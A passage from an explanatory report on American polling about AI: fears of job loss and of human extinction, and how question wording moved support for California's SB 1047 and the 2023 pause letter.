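Other headlines about job fears are also unclear about whose jobs are meant. The American Bazaar's *Over 50% Americans fear job loss over AI, new poll shows* (2026) covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll from June 2026. Its summary refers to fear of "AI-driven job losses", which could be anyone's, although the headline sounds as if half of Americans expect to lose their own jobs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans for its Public Record project and found that 64% feared job loss. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error below half a percentage point, but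 the result still isn't comparable with Gallup's because Gallup asked a narrower question.

### How time frames and answer options change the result

Figures for personal job worry also depend on how far ahead people are asked to look, and on whether they are asked how worried they are or how likely they think they are to lose their jobs. Questions about likelihood produce the lowest figures. *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* (Makridis, 2026) uses Gallup surveys of the same panel of workers between 2023 and early 2026. In most rounds, 3 to 4% said it was very likely that new technology, automation or AI would eliminate their job within five years. In early 2026, about 19% said it was very or somewhat likely. LatestLY (2026) gives 18% for February, up from 15% in 2025.

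| Poll | Whose jobs | Period | Answer counted | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Jobs in the US | 20 years | Expect fewer | 71 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | Job opportunities for people | None given | Expect a decrease | 70 |
| Blue Rose Research, March 2026 | Own or a family member's | 1 year | Concerned | 56 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | Own (workers only) | None given | Very or somewhat concerned | 30 |
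| Saad, August 2026 | Own (workers only) | Near future | Worried | 27 |
| Makridis, early 2026 | Own (workers only) | 5 years | Very or somewhat likely | 19 |
| Makridis, most rounds 2023–2026 | Own (workers only) | 5 years | Very likely | 3–4 |

The 56% in the table comes from *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a presentation by Blue Rose Research, a polling firm aligned with the Democratic Party. The firm asked 6,594 people in online panels how concerned they were about AI's effects. Concern rose as the questions became less specific to the respondent's household: 72% were concerned that AI would drive down wages "for people like you", 77% that it would eliminate entire industries, and 79% that young people would find fewer openings. The 56% is much higher than Quinnipiac's 30%, even though the question covers only the next year, partly because it asks about the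 whole family and respondents can say yes if just one relative is vulnerable.

Blue Rose also asked about losing a job in the next year without giving a cause, and 52% were concerned. Anyone who loses a job to AI also loses a job, so mentioning AI should have lowered the figure, but the figure was four points higher. People evidently report how they feel about the particular threat that the mention of AI brings to mind, rather than working out a probability. The 52% also suggests that many people who fear losing a job to AI would be anxious about their jobs anyway.

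Asking about a longer period should raise the share of workers who expect to lose their job, and there is some evidence that it does. In May 2017, 26% of workers said technology would eliminate their job within 20 years (Gallup 2017). Three months later, 13% worried about it happening in the near future. But the second question asked about worry rather than expectation, which may also explain some of the difference. A more recent comparison shows no effect. UNH Survey Center (2026) found that one in five workers in New Hampshire thought they were likely to lose their job to AI within ten years, about the same as Gallup's national figure for five years. New Hampshire may differ from the country as a whole, or few people may distinguish carefully between five years and ten.

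Lists can also produce odd results. In December 2025, Blue Rose asked 6,265 people to tick every statement that was true of them in a list about their finances. Only 34% ticked "I have a secure job". The sample included retired people, and people often skip items on a long list, so this does not mean that two thirds of Americans feel insecure at work. Only 75% ticked that they had health insurance, although about nine in ten Americans have it. Gallup avoids this problem by asking about each worry separately. If it had asked workers to pick their single greatest worry, the figure for technology would almost certainly be well below 27%, because many workers would pick pay or benefits instead.

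### Young people, experts and other countries

Young adults are the most pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 survey, 81% of Generation Z adults (born from 1997 on) expected AI to reduce job opportunities, compared with 71% of millennials, 66% of baby boomers and 57% of the oldest generation. Generation Z adults were also the most likely to say they knew a good amount or a great deal about AI.

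Young people have reasons besides AI to be pessimistic. In a survey by the research firm Generation Lab, reported in Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 78% of young adults said it would be very or somewhat difficult to find a job if they were looking today, and nearly all were concerned about the cost of living. Yet 71% were at least as comfortable with AI as they had been a year earlier. Cyrus Beschloss, who runs Generation Lab, said AI was an easy "faceless" thing to blame. Some young people who predict that AI will cut jobs may be expressing their existing dissatisfaction with the labour market.

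AI experts are less pessimistic about jobs than the public. In 2024, Pew asked roughly 1,000 people in the United States who work on AI how it would affect jobs over the next 20 years, and 39% expected fewer jobs, compared with 64% of the public. The experts know more about what the technology can do, but most are not labour economists, and their careers benefit from AI. Their answers predate two years of rapid progress, so the gap may have changed.

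Nor are Americans unusual, since expectations of job losses also outweighed expectations of job growth in Pew's 37-country survey.

### Does worry match exposure to AI?

Workers are more likely to fear losing their jobs if AI can do more of their tasks. Makridis found this by matching the Gallup panel to a measure of how many of an occupation's tasks generative AI can perform at least as well as a person. The difference in fear between more and less exposed occupations began to widen in early 2026. People who used AI at least several times a week were also more than twice as likely as occasional users to think they would lose their job to technology within five years. This is evidence against the common assumption that people fear AI because they are unfamiliar with it. Workers may be learning how much of their job AI can do by using it.

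Workers in equally exposed jobs report different levels of fear. Makridis found that workers who strongly agreed that their employer cared about their wellbeing, or that they felt respected, were six to seven points less likely to report fear. Gallup concludes that good managers reassure people. It followed the same workers over time, so fixed differences in personality can't explain the result, but workers might stop feeling respected because they see cuts coming. Gallup also sells management advice, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

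Worry also varies with income. In Gallup's 2023 survey, 36% of workers with household incomes under $50,000 worried that technology would make their jobs obsolete, compared with 17% of those on $100,000 or more. The lower-income group had only 80 people, but the difference is still larger than chance would explain. Low-income workers worried more even though generative AI tends to overlap more with well-paid office work than with low-paid manual jobs. Technology adds to a general lack of job security among these workers, who were also more than twice as likely to worry about layoffs (37% against 15%).

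The Center Square's poll shows a similar pattern by education, which its pollster, Mike Noble, attributed to less educated people being less "plugged in". The Gallup results on frequent users make that explanation doubtful. But not all low-income workers see AI as a threat. Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026) reports that 48% of polled workers earning under $50,000 saw potential in AI, while 52% were "fearful or unclear" about what it could do to their jobs. Because the second category combines fear with uncertainty, it doesn't show how many were afraid.

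Labour-market data from 2026 fit both the calm of most workers and the pessimism about job opportunities. *Concern about finding a job is spiking* (Brown and Rothschild, 2026) reports that new claims for unemployment benefits had stayed below 200,000 for a month, which has rarely happened since the 1960s. But hiring was weak, and in September Americans put their chance of finding a new job within three months of a layoff at just 46%. In such a market, people with jobs are safe, but those looking for work, many of them young, have a hard time finding it. Hiring could also be weak for reasons unrelated to AI.

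Public concern about the job market has also grown. In a Pew survey that ended in early October 2026, 48% of American adults were very concerned about people who want work being unable to find it, up from 27% in July 2022. Pew's question doesn't mention AI, so the rise doesn't measure how many people blame AI. But in the same survey, half were very concerned about AI's role in the economy.

A sizeable minority say they have already seen AI take jobs. More than a quarter of the young adults in Generation Lab's survey said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had, according to Berkowitz, and 23% of Pennsylvanians told Emerson College Polling that they knew someone who had. Such figures can be high even when few people have lost work, because many people hear about each case. If about 100 acquaintances heard about each job loss, and the losses were spread evenly across the population,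 23% of people would know somebody affected even if only about one in 400 had lost a job to AI. Some reports will also be mistaken, since workers can't always tell whether they lost a job because of AI.

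## How many people fear that AI could end humanity?

In 2023, from 4% to 59% of Americans seemed to take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously, depending on how pollsters asked. Most of these results are from April to June, so changes in opinion explain little of the spread.

The lowest figure is 4%, the share of US adults who picked AI as the single most likely cause of human extinction in a survey by Rethink Priorities (Elsey and Moss, 2023, *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*). The survey questioned 2,444 adults in April 2023 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In the same survey, 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction in the next 10 years, and 22% said the same of the next 50 years.

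Polls that asked in other ways got very different figures. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, asked Americans to name three likely causes of human extinction in their own words, and about 7% included AI, according to Rethink Priorities. In April, YouGov found that 44% of Americans thought AI was very or somewhat likely to end the human race, and 46% were concerned about it. In June, 59% told Rethink Priorities they agreed with a public statement that the risk should be a global priority.

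| What respondents did | Survey | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Picked AI as the single most likely cause of extinction | Elsey and Moss, April 2023 | 4 |
| Named AI, unprompted, among three likely causes | Existential Risk Observatory, 2023 | About 7 |
| Called extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years | Elsey and Moss, April 2023 | 9 |
| Called it at least moderately likely within 50 years | Elsey and Moss, April 2023 | 22 |
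| Called it very or somewhat likely, with no time limit | YouGov, April 2023 | 44 |
| Were very or somewhat concerned about it | YouGov, April 2023 | 46 |
| Agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority | Rethink Priorities, June 2023 | 59 |

### What each question measures

When respondents were asked for the single most likely cause of humanity's end, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI. Climate change came second, and asteroid impacts and pandemics also ranked above AI. Many more than 4% may have taken AI seriously, because someone who gave AI a 20% chance of ending humanity and nuclear war a 25% chance would have picked nuclear war.

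In these surveys, fewer people named AI as a likely cause of human extinction when they had to think of causes themselves than when they chose from a list. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name the three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". About 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. The Existential Risk Observatory got about 11% for AI in the Netherlands. But when YouGov gave British people a list in 2023 and let them choose up to three causes, about 17% chose robots or AI. In the United States, YouGov (2025) found that 16% chose it from a similar list that August.

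A list can also lower the figure for a threat. Only 38% chose climate change from the British list, 20 points fewer than mentioned it in their own words. One reason is that people tended to choose about two causes from the list, whereas nearly everyone who answered the open question gave three. Even so, more people chose AI from the list than named it themselves. Rethink Priorities suggests two possible explanations, which the surveys can't distinguish: people may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until they see it listed, or they may think of it but worry about looking silly.

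Questions about likelihood better measure what people believe, but the answers depend heavily on the time period. The same respondents answered for both 10 and 50 years, so different samples can't explain the rise from 9% to 22%. YouGov set no time limit, and some of the 44% may have been thinking of the very distant future. The scales also differed. Elsey and Moss offered "slightly likely" below "moderately likely", and many people with a faint suspicion about AI probably chose it. On YouGov's scale, such people might well have chosen "somewhat likely".

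The word "concerned" is harder to interpret. Elsey and Moss point out that people might use it to report how likely they think extinction is, how bad it would be, how anxious they feel, or some mixture of these. Almost everyone thinks extinction would be bad, so a person could be "somewhat concerned" about a possibility they considered remote. To separate these meanings, Elsey and Moss asked how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects. Only 28% worried a fair amount or more, well below YouGov's 46%, even though the question covered every harm from AI, including job losses.

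People might also have hidden their real views for fear of seeming unhinged or naive. Because people may be more honest about others than about themselves, Elsey and Moss asked respondents to guess what share of Americans thought extinction from AI within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median was 13%, compared with the 9% who said they held that view. Some respondents may therefore have understated their own fears, or they may have overestimated other people's, but even the average guess is far below 46%.

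### Why people rejected the global-priority statement

The 59% in the table agreed with a statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. Many AI scientists and company leaders signed the statement, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares this risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Another 26% of respondents disagreed with it.

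People can agree with this statement without being afraid or believing that extinction is likely. Someone who put the risk at 1% could reasonably want governments to reduce it, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. Some people's tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of content probably raised the figure as well.

Rethink Priorities later put the statement to a new sample and asked people to explain their answers. About 31% disagreed this time (a little over 300 people), and the researchers sorted their comments by theme. The most common objection, from 36% of those who disagreed, was that other problems mattered more. Many compared AI with nuclear war and pandemics, and others mentioned climate change. Another 23% said AI would not cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet. Smaller groups thought humans would always control AI (9%), pointed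 to its benefits (9%) or considered it incapable of such harm (5%). Only 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction.

Only about 7% of everyone surveyed both rejected the statement and wrote that AI would not cause extinction. Others may have thought so without writing it, and people often don't know the real reasons for their opinions. Still, much of the opposition seems to have been to the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics, so some opponents might support action on AI if the statement left out that comparison.

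Among respondents who disagreed with the statement, 43% of younger people and 28% of older people said that other problems mattered more. This is a little surprising, because young people report more concern about extinction from AI. The reason may be climate change, which worries many of them and which the statement omits. Rethink Priorities found the difference while looking through the data for patterns, so it needs confirming in another survey.

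### How YouGov rewrote its poll

On April 3, 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Nineteen percent said they were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. The combined 46% became the best-known figure on extinction risk.

Critics on social media and in the press objected that the poll led people towards this answer. It had only three questions, and the one on extinction came last. The first was about whether AI would overtake human intelligence. In the second, about a pause in AI development, respondents read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one, citing "profound risks to society and humanity".

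YouGov responded to the criticism by running a new poll of 1,000 adult citizens from April 7 to 11. It dropped the question about AI's intelligence and moved the question about a pause to after those on extinction. The new poll first asked how likely humanity was to end, from any cause, within various periods ranging from ten years to a million, and how concerned people were about that. It then asked about nine possible causes, including AI. Respondents could say it was "impossible" for a given cause to end the human race, and those who did skipped the question about how concerned they were about it.

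The result hardly changed, with 18% very concerned about AI and 28% somewhat concerned, again totaling 46%. One in ten thought it impossible for AI to end the human race. Conjointly, another research firm, asked its own sample the same question and got similar results.

The second poll is good evidence that the 46% did not depend on the alarming lead-in, or on AI being the only threat mentioned. The margin of error on the difference between the two polls is about 3 points, so the changes together probably had little effect. But YouGov made them all at once and did not randomly assign people to the old and new versions. Removing the lead-in could have lowered concern while opening with the end of humanity raised it. A split-ballot experiment that varied one feature at a time would have separated these effects.

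Both polls also kept the features of the question that are hardest to interpret. They asked how "concerned" respondents were about a "possibility" with no time limit, and they named AI as the cause. The second poll contains evidence that naming a cause matters a great deal. Before it mentioned any causes, 43% of respondents said they were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, but 66% later said they were concerned that nuclear weapons would end it. This is illogical, because anyone concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race should also be concerned about the human race ending. YouGov describes this as an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event to be more likely than a general one that includes it.

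A simpler explanation is that people answered the easier question of whether nuclear weapons worried them. If so, some of the 46% were reporting a general unease about AI. A separate YouGov survey also suggests this. When it asked about "a technology", rather than AI, ending the human race, 41% were concerned. Since AI is a technology, this figure should be at least as high as the one for AI, but it was no higher.

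At 46%, AI ranked fifth of the nine causes in the April poll, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%), and just ahead of an act of God (42%). A quarter of respondents were concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes. In YouGov's 2025 survey, where people could choose up to three likely causes from a list, only 2% chose an alien invasion. Evidently, many people will say they are somewhat concerned about almost any catastrophe a pollster mentions.

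### Why average probabilities mislead

Some surveys ask for a percentage instead of using words like "concerned" and "likely". When Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100, the most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. A headline could accurately report that the typical American sees a 15% chance of extinction, even though the most common answer was far lower.

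Averages are a poor summary when answers cluster in this way. Many people answer 0% because they dismiss the idea, and many answer 50% to say that they have no idea. Suppose that out of 100 people, 45 answer 0%, ten answer 10%, 40 answer 50% and five answer 100%. The mean is 26%, although nobody gave an answer close to it. If the 40 people who said 50% meant "don't know", the mean among the other 60 is 10%.

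The median also has a weakness, because it can move sharply when a few people change their answers. In this example it is 10%, but if six people switched from 0% to 50%, it would jump to 50%, while the mean would rise by only three points. A small difference between two samples could therefore look like a large rise in public fear. Pollsters can avoid the problem by publishing the whole distribution, or the share of people above a few thresholds, and by offering a "don't know" option so that fewer people answer 50% when they mean they don't know.

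### Has concern grown since 2023?

Americans are about as concerned about extinction from AI as they were in April 2023, at least on YouGov's question, which is the best available for comparisons over time. YouGov (2023) asked it again that November, followed by YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026). The late 2024 figure comes from MarketingProfs, a marketing publication that reported on the survey.

| Survey | Very or somewhat concerned (%) | Very concerned (%) |
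|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 46 | 19 |
| April 7–11, 2023 (rewritten poll) | 46 | 18 |
| November 20, 2023 | 43 | 18 |
| November 27–December 3, 2024 | 36 | – |
| March 2025 | 37 | – |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 43 | 16 |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 45 | 18 |

Concern fell by about 10 points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, then recovered. Recent surveys in the series had about 1,100 respondents each, so the margin of error for a change between two surveys is roughly 5 points. The recovery from 36% to 45% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 43% and 45% could easily be. The share who were very concerned was between 16% and 19% every time YouGov published it, despite three years of rapid progress in AI.

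The 2023 and 2026 surveys used the same wording but placed the question differently. In 2023 it came third in a very short poll. In 2026 it was the last of 30 published questions, nearly all about AI, and followed questions on deepfakes, surveillance and the use of deadly force. Those earlier questions may have raised concern a little, but the rewritten 2023 poll suggests that the answers don't depend much on what comes before.

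Despite the apparent stability, liberals and conservatives have also diverged. In September 2026, YouGov reported that 61% of liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives had barely changed, from 45% to 44% (YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*). Unless moderates became less concerned over the same period, overall concern must have risen above its 2023 level.

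Several other recent polls have found majorities, but none is directly comparable with this series. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) cites an October 2025 Yahoo News/YouGov survey of 1,770 adults in which 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. That is 9 points more than the 44% who called extinction likely in April 2023, but the earlier poll offered "impossible" as an answer and also asked about eight other causes. The figure also depends heavily on who asks and how. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that only 27% of registered voters called extinction likely.

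More polls followed in September 2026, after a series of public warnings from people in the industry. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. A week later, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) covered a new national poll. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two thirds in the same poll saw a moderate risk. The first headline gives a stronger impression than the second, because seeing a moderate risk is not quite the same as being afraid.

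On September 30, the Quinnipiac University Poll reported the highest figure so far, with 73% of Americans concerned that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival", including 38% who were very concerned. This is 28 points above YouGov's result from the spring. Part of the gap comes from people without an opinion, who made up 18% of YouGov's sample and only about 2% of Quinnipiac's. Among people who gave an opinion, the gap is 20 points, with 54% concerned in YouGov's survey and 74% in Quinnipiac's.

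The wording probably explains much of the difference. YouGov asked about AI causing the end of the human race, whereas Quinnipiac asked about a potential threat to survival, a much weaker claim. The September warnings may also have increased concern, and Quinnipiac used a different kind of sample. Without an earlier Quinnipiac poll that asked the same question, we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

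When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Many people who say that AI threatens human survival may therefore be picturing a war or a terrorist attack rather than AI acting on its own.

### A shallow worry, or an answer produced by the question?

One reading of these results is that many Americans have a real but shallow worry about extinction from AI. They think it could happen and don't like the idea, but they rarely think about it. This would explain why so few people mention AI unprompted and so many say they are concerned once a pollster brings it up. It would also explain why fewer people are very concerned about extinction than about other harms. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 18% were very concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 45% about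 it replacing jobs and 63% about deepfakes. Even the least worrying of the 15 other harms in the survey, the reinforcement of social biases, had 37% very concerned. People's behaviour also fits this reading. In the Yahoo News survey, where most respondents thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, 85% of chatbot users found chatbots at least somewhat helpful.

The other reading is that the question itself produces most of the concern. On this view, people have never thought about the end of the human race, and when asked about it they give the answer that seems appropriate. The best evidence for this is that a quarter of Americans were concerned about an alien invasion, and that more people feared extinction from nuclear weapons than feared extinction from any cause. Careless respondents may add to the concern. Opt-in panels have the most trouble with careless answers among young adults,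 and adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned about AI ending humanity (60% against 30%). The age gap was about as large for an alien invasion. But there was no age gap for nuclear weapons or world war, so carelessness can't be the whole explanation.

In the 2026 survey, 76% were at least somewhat concerned about AI replacing jobs, compared with 45% for extinction, so a large minority worried about jobs but not about extinction. This suggests that people were not only expressing a general dislike of AI, which should have produced similar levels of concern about each harm.

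Concern doesn't seem to come from ignorance of AI either. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In late 2024, 36% of people overall were concerned, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. This is only modest evidence that better-informed people worry more, because frequent users tend to be young and people may exaggerate how much they know.

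Answers about AI risk also correlate with other opinions about AI. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of a nationally representative sample of Americans, and found that people who saw more risk in advanced AI were more likely to support both slowing its development and banning some systems. Elsey and Moss similarly found that people who expected extinction within 50 years worried more about AI and were more likely to support a pause. Random answers would not produce these patterns, though a tendency to agree with every statement might. Expecting AI to do more harm than good predicted daily worry better than expecting extinction did, so more ordinary harms may cause most of the worry, even among people who believe in the extinction risk.

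The shift among liberals is hard to explain by question wording alone. The wording did not change, yet concern rose by 19 points among liberals and not at all among conservatives, so something outside the survey must have moved liberals. They may have come to fear extinction more, or they may have come to distrust AI companies and used the question to say so. In August 2025, YouGov asked people to choose likely causes of extinction from a list, and 12% of Democrats chose robots or AI, compared with 18% of Republicans. That difference is barely larger than chance would explain, and 56% of Democrats used one of their three choices on climate change. Still, the group most concerned about AI ending humanity may not be the group most likely to name it as a cause.

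Both readings are probably right about different people. Roughly one American in ten mentions AI unprompted or thinks extinction is a serious possibility within a decade, and their worry is likely to be real. Nearly one in five say they are very concerned. The rest of the 46% chose "somewhat concerned", and their answers are the most likely to change with the wording. Interviewing the same people twice, some months apart, would show how many of them hold a lasting opinion. A steady overall percentage can't show this, because it could stay the same even if many people changed their minds, as long as the changes cancelled out.

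## How does wording change support for AI policies?

In the summer of 2024, polls put support for the California AI bill SB 1047 anywhere from 28% to 70%. The bill would have required companies that build the largest AI models to write plans for preventing mass casualties or damage. According to The American Prospect, it covered only developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model. The state attorney general could have sued a developer if its model caused harm or was about to, and the developer had ignored its own safety plan or fallen short of industry best practice. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Few voters can have known what was in it, so most respondents were probably judging whatever description the pollster gave them.

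### Three questions about one bill

The 28% comes from a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, a business group that opposed SB 1047. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reports that 46% of the poll's 1,005 likely voters were against the bill. A month earlier, the AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) had found 59% of 1,000 Californians in favour and 20% against. The institute campaigns for regulation to prevent AI catastrophes and openly aims to shape public opinion as well as measure it.

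After critics objected to its polls, the AI Policy Institute wrote a new question about SB1047 with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and a critic of the bill. In September, 62% of the 1,018 likely voters who were asked this question supported the bill and 25% opposed it (*2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*).

| | Rosenblatt, for the Chamber (August) | AI Policy Institute (July) | AI Policy Institute with Ball (September) |
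|---|---|---|---|
| What the bill does | Creates an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" | Makes companies "conduct safety tests" | Requires safety protocols, audits and certification, and creates "a new state board" |
| Who pays, and for what | "Small startup companies", for not obeying "state bureaucrats" | Developers who cause "catastrophic harm" without "appropriate precautions" | Developers who violate the law, if the attorney general sues |
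| Supporters' argument | None | AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Opponents' argument | Companies will leave and take jobs with them | "Red tape" will drive companies out and hurt small developers | Power in the AI industry will become concentrated, and open-source AI will suffer |
| Support (%) | 28 | 59 | 62 |
| Oppose (%) | 46 | 20 | 25 |
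| Neither (%) | 26 | 22 | 13 |

The Chamber's question did not explain what the bill was for. It does not include the word "safety", and the only offence it mentions is failing to carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". The phrase "small startup companies" is the most misleading part, because a company that spends over $100 million on a single model is not small. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists which developers the bill covers among several points that opponents misdescribed. A spokesperson for the Chamber told The American Prospect that the wording came directly from the bill and highlighted its financial penalties.

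The preceding question probably lowered support too. In it, respondents read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years, a large increase for a state with about 18 million. They then rated how important it was for California to lead the industry, and 80% called it very or somewhat important. Immediately afterwards, they read that SB 1047 might drive companies and jobs away.

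The AI Policy Institute's July question is more balanced, but it still isn't neutral. Hardly anyone objects to "safety tests" or "appropriate precautions", and the opponents' argument includes an accusation of "fear mongering", which may have put some people off the opponents' side. The question also leaves out the new state regulator that the bill then included. When the institute asked about the regulator separately, only 53% supported it, compared with 74% who supported requiring safety measures. Most of the lost support went to "not sure", and opposition rose only from 5% to 13%. Even so, a pollster could probably change support for the bill considerably by choosing which of its real features to describe.

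Support also fell when the institute asked the same July respondents what politicians should do. While 59% supported the bill, 52% wanted Newsom to sign it and 47% wanted their representatives to vote for it. Opposition fell as well, and the share answering "not sure" rose from 22% to 38%. Many people evidently liked the bill as described but were less willing to tell a legislator how to vote on it.

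### What the joint version settles

The three polls did not randomly assign question wordings to respondents, and they differed in other ways. The pollsters drew separate samples on different dates, and Rosenblatt offered "neutral" where the institute offered "not sure". The legislature also amended the bill over the summer to meet objections from the AI company Anthropic. The 31-point gap in support between the Chamber's poll and the institute's July poll is about five times its margin of error, so it isn't due to chance, but these differences could explain some of it.

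The wording probably explains most of the gap, because no other difference between the polls looks large enough. The AI Policy Institute found 65% in favour and 25% against in early August, just before the Chamber's poll, and 70% in favour late that month. For a change in public opinion to explain the Chamber's result, support would have had to fall to 28% and recover within a few weeks.

In the joint version, which a critic helped write and which mentions the new state board and the lawsuits, support still outweighed opposition by more than two to one. The institute's majority therefore did not depend on a pro-regulation group having sole control of the wording. Support was 62%, down from 70% in late August, so Ball's involvement may have lowered it by a few points, but the result was still far from the Chamber's.

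But the joint version was not perfectly neutral. It gave the bill's official name, the "Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act", which sounds promotional, and it put the supporters' argument last. The opponents' argument was about concentrated power and open-source software, which probably matter less to most voters than jobs. However, the July question included a warning that companies might leave California, and support was still 59%, so the missing jobs argument alone can't explain the difference from the Chamber's result.

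Support also fell below 62% when the institute gave the same respondents more information. After reading fuller arguments from each side, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When they also read who was on each side, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for the bill and the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi against it, the split was 48% to 33%. The lead shrank from 37 points to 26 and then to 15. A real campaign, in which voters hear from both sides repeatedly, might have reduced it further.

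Supporters of the bill also published one-sided questions. For the *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) from Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor of SB 1047, YouGov asked 1,136 voters nationwide about a bill to make companies test for catastrophic risks, such as AI shutting down the power grid, and "add reasonable safeguards". The question included no argument against the bill, and 78% supported it, 12% opposed it and 10% were not sure. A second question was whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill. It had no "not sure" option, and 80% chose "sign it" and 20% "reject it".

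Economic Security Project Action put the 80% in the headline of its press release, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). Removing the "not sure" option barely raised support but increased opposition by two thirds. People without an opinion may prefer to leave the law as it is if they have to choose.

### Was the Chamber's poll a push poll?

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, called the Chamber's question "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen". Pollsters use the term differently. According to AAPOR (2022), a push poll is political telemarketing that pretends to be research. The callers want to change votes and have little interest in the answers. They call thousands of people, ask one or a few questions that are nearly all hostile, and hide who they are.

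The Chamber's poll doesn't fit this description, because its pollster interviewed 1,005 people, far too few to change an election in California, and recorded and reported their answers. It was closer to a message test, in which a campaign tries out arguments to see which work. AAPOR considers message tests legitimate and accepts that they may use strong political language, but asks whether they contain false or misleading statements. The claim about small startups makes the Chamber's question hard to defend by that standard.

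A slanted question can mislead people who never took the poll, because most of them see only the percentages. According to The American Prospect, a Politico newsletter read by people in California politics reported the Chamber's result before the Chamber had published the questions. On the other side, the Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) presented the AI Policy Institute's July poll as evidence of "overwhelming support", though it linked to the full results.

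### Support for a six-month pause

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Polls on this proposal include a randomised test of wording, which the SB 1047 polls lack.

YouGov first asked about the pause on April 3, in the question that cited the fears of more than 1,000 technology leaders. The question gave people a reason and an authority for supporting the pause, but no opposing argument. A week later, YouGov randomly gave new respondents one of three wordings. One was the original, another left out the letter, and the third added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research offering "enormous social and economic benefits". Elsey and Moss asked their own version that month.

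| Survey (2023) | What respondents read first | Support (%) | Oppose (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 3 | Leaders' letter | 69 | 13 | 18 |
| YouGov, April 7–11 | Nothing | 57 | 22 | 21 |
| YouGov, April 7–11 | Leaders' letter | 61 | 19 | 20 |
| YouGov, April 7–11 | Leaders' letter and critics' reply | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Elsey and Moss, April | "Some" leaders for, "other" leaders against | 51 | 25 | 24 |

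YouGov concluded that wording had little effect here, and the experiment rules out an effect as large as the one in the SB 1047 polls. But each version went to only about 330 people, so the gap between any two has a margin of error of more than 7 points, and the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 5 or 6 points.

Support for the original wording fell from 69% in the first poll to 61% in the second. That drop is larger than any difference between the three wordings, and slightly larger than chance would explain. Support may have been higher in the first poll because the question followed one about AI overtaking human intelligence, or because the letter was recent news.

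Elsey and Moss attribute their lower figure to more neutral wording. They mentioned "some" technology leaders instead of "more than 1,000", and they attributed the opposing argument to "other technology leaders", whereas YouGov's two-sided version attributed it to unnamed critics. Their respondents could therefore see the two sides as equals, which may well explain much of the 9-point gap. Elsey and Moss also offered a neutral option, but this probably mattered little, because the share who took neither side was only slightly higher than in YouGov's survey. Their Prolific sample may also have been more relaxed about technology than YouGov's.

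Poll results can differ widely even when the wording is nearly the same. In the Elsey and Moss survey, 70% of Americans wanted a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 21% did not. Monmouth University had asked almost the same question in January 2023 and found 55% in favour and 41% against. The samples differed and news about AI had multiplied between the two surveys, so the 15-point gap in support need not mean that either pollster slanted the question.

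### The dispute over Blue Rose's poll

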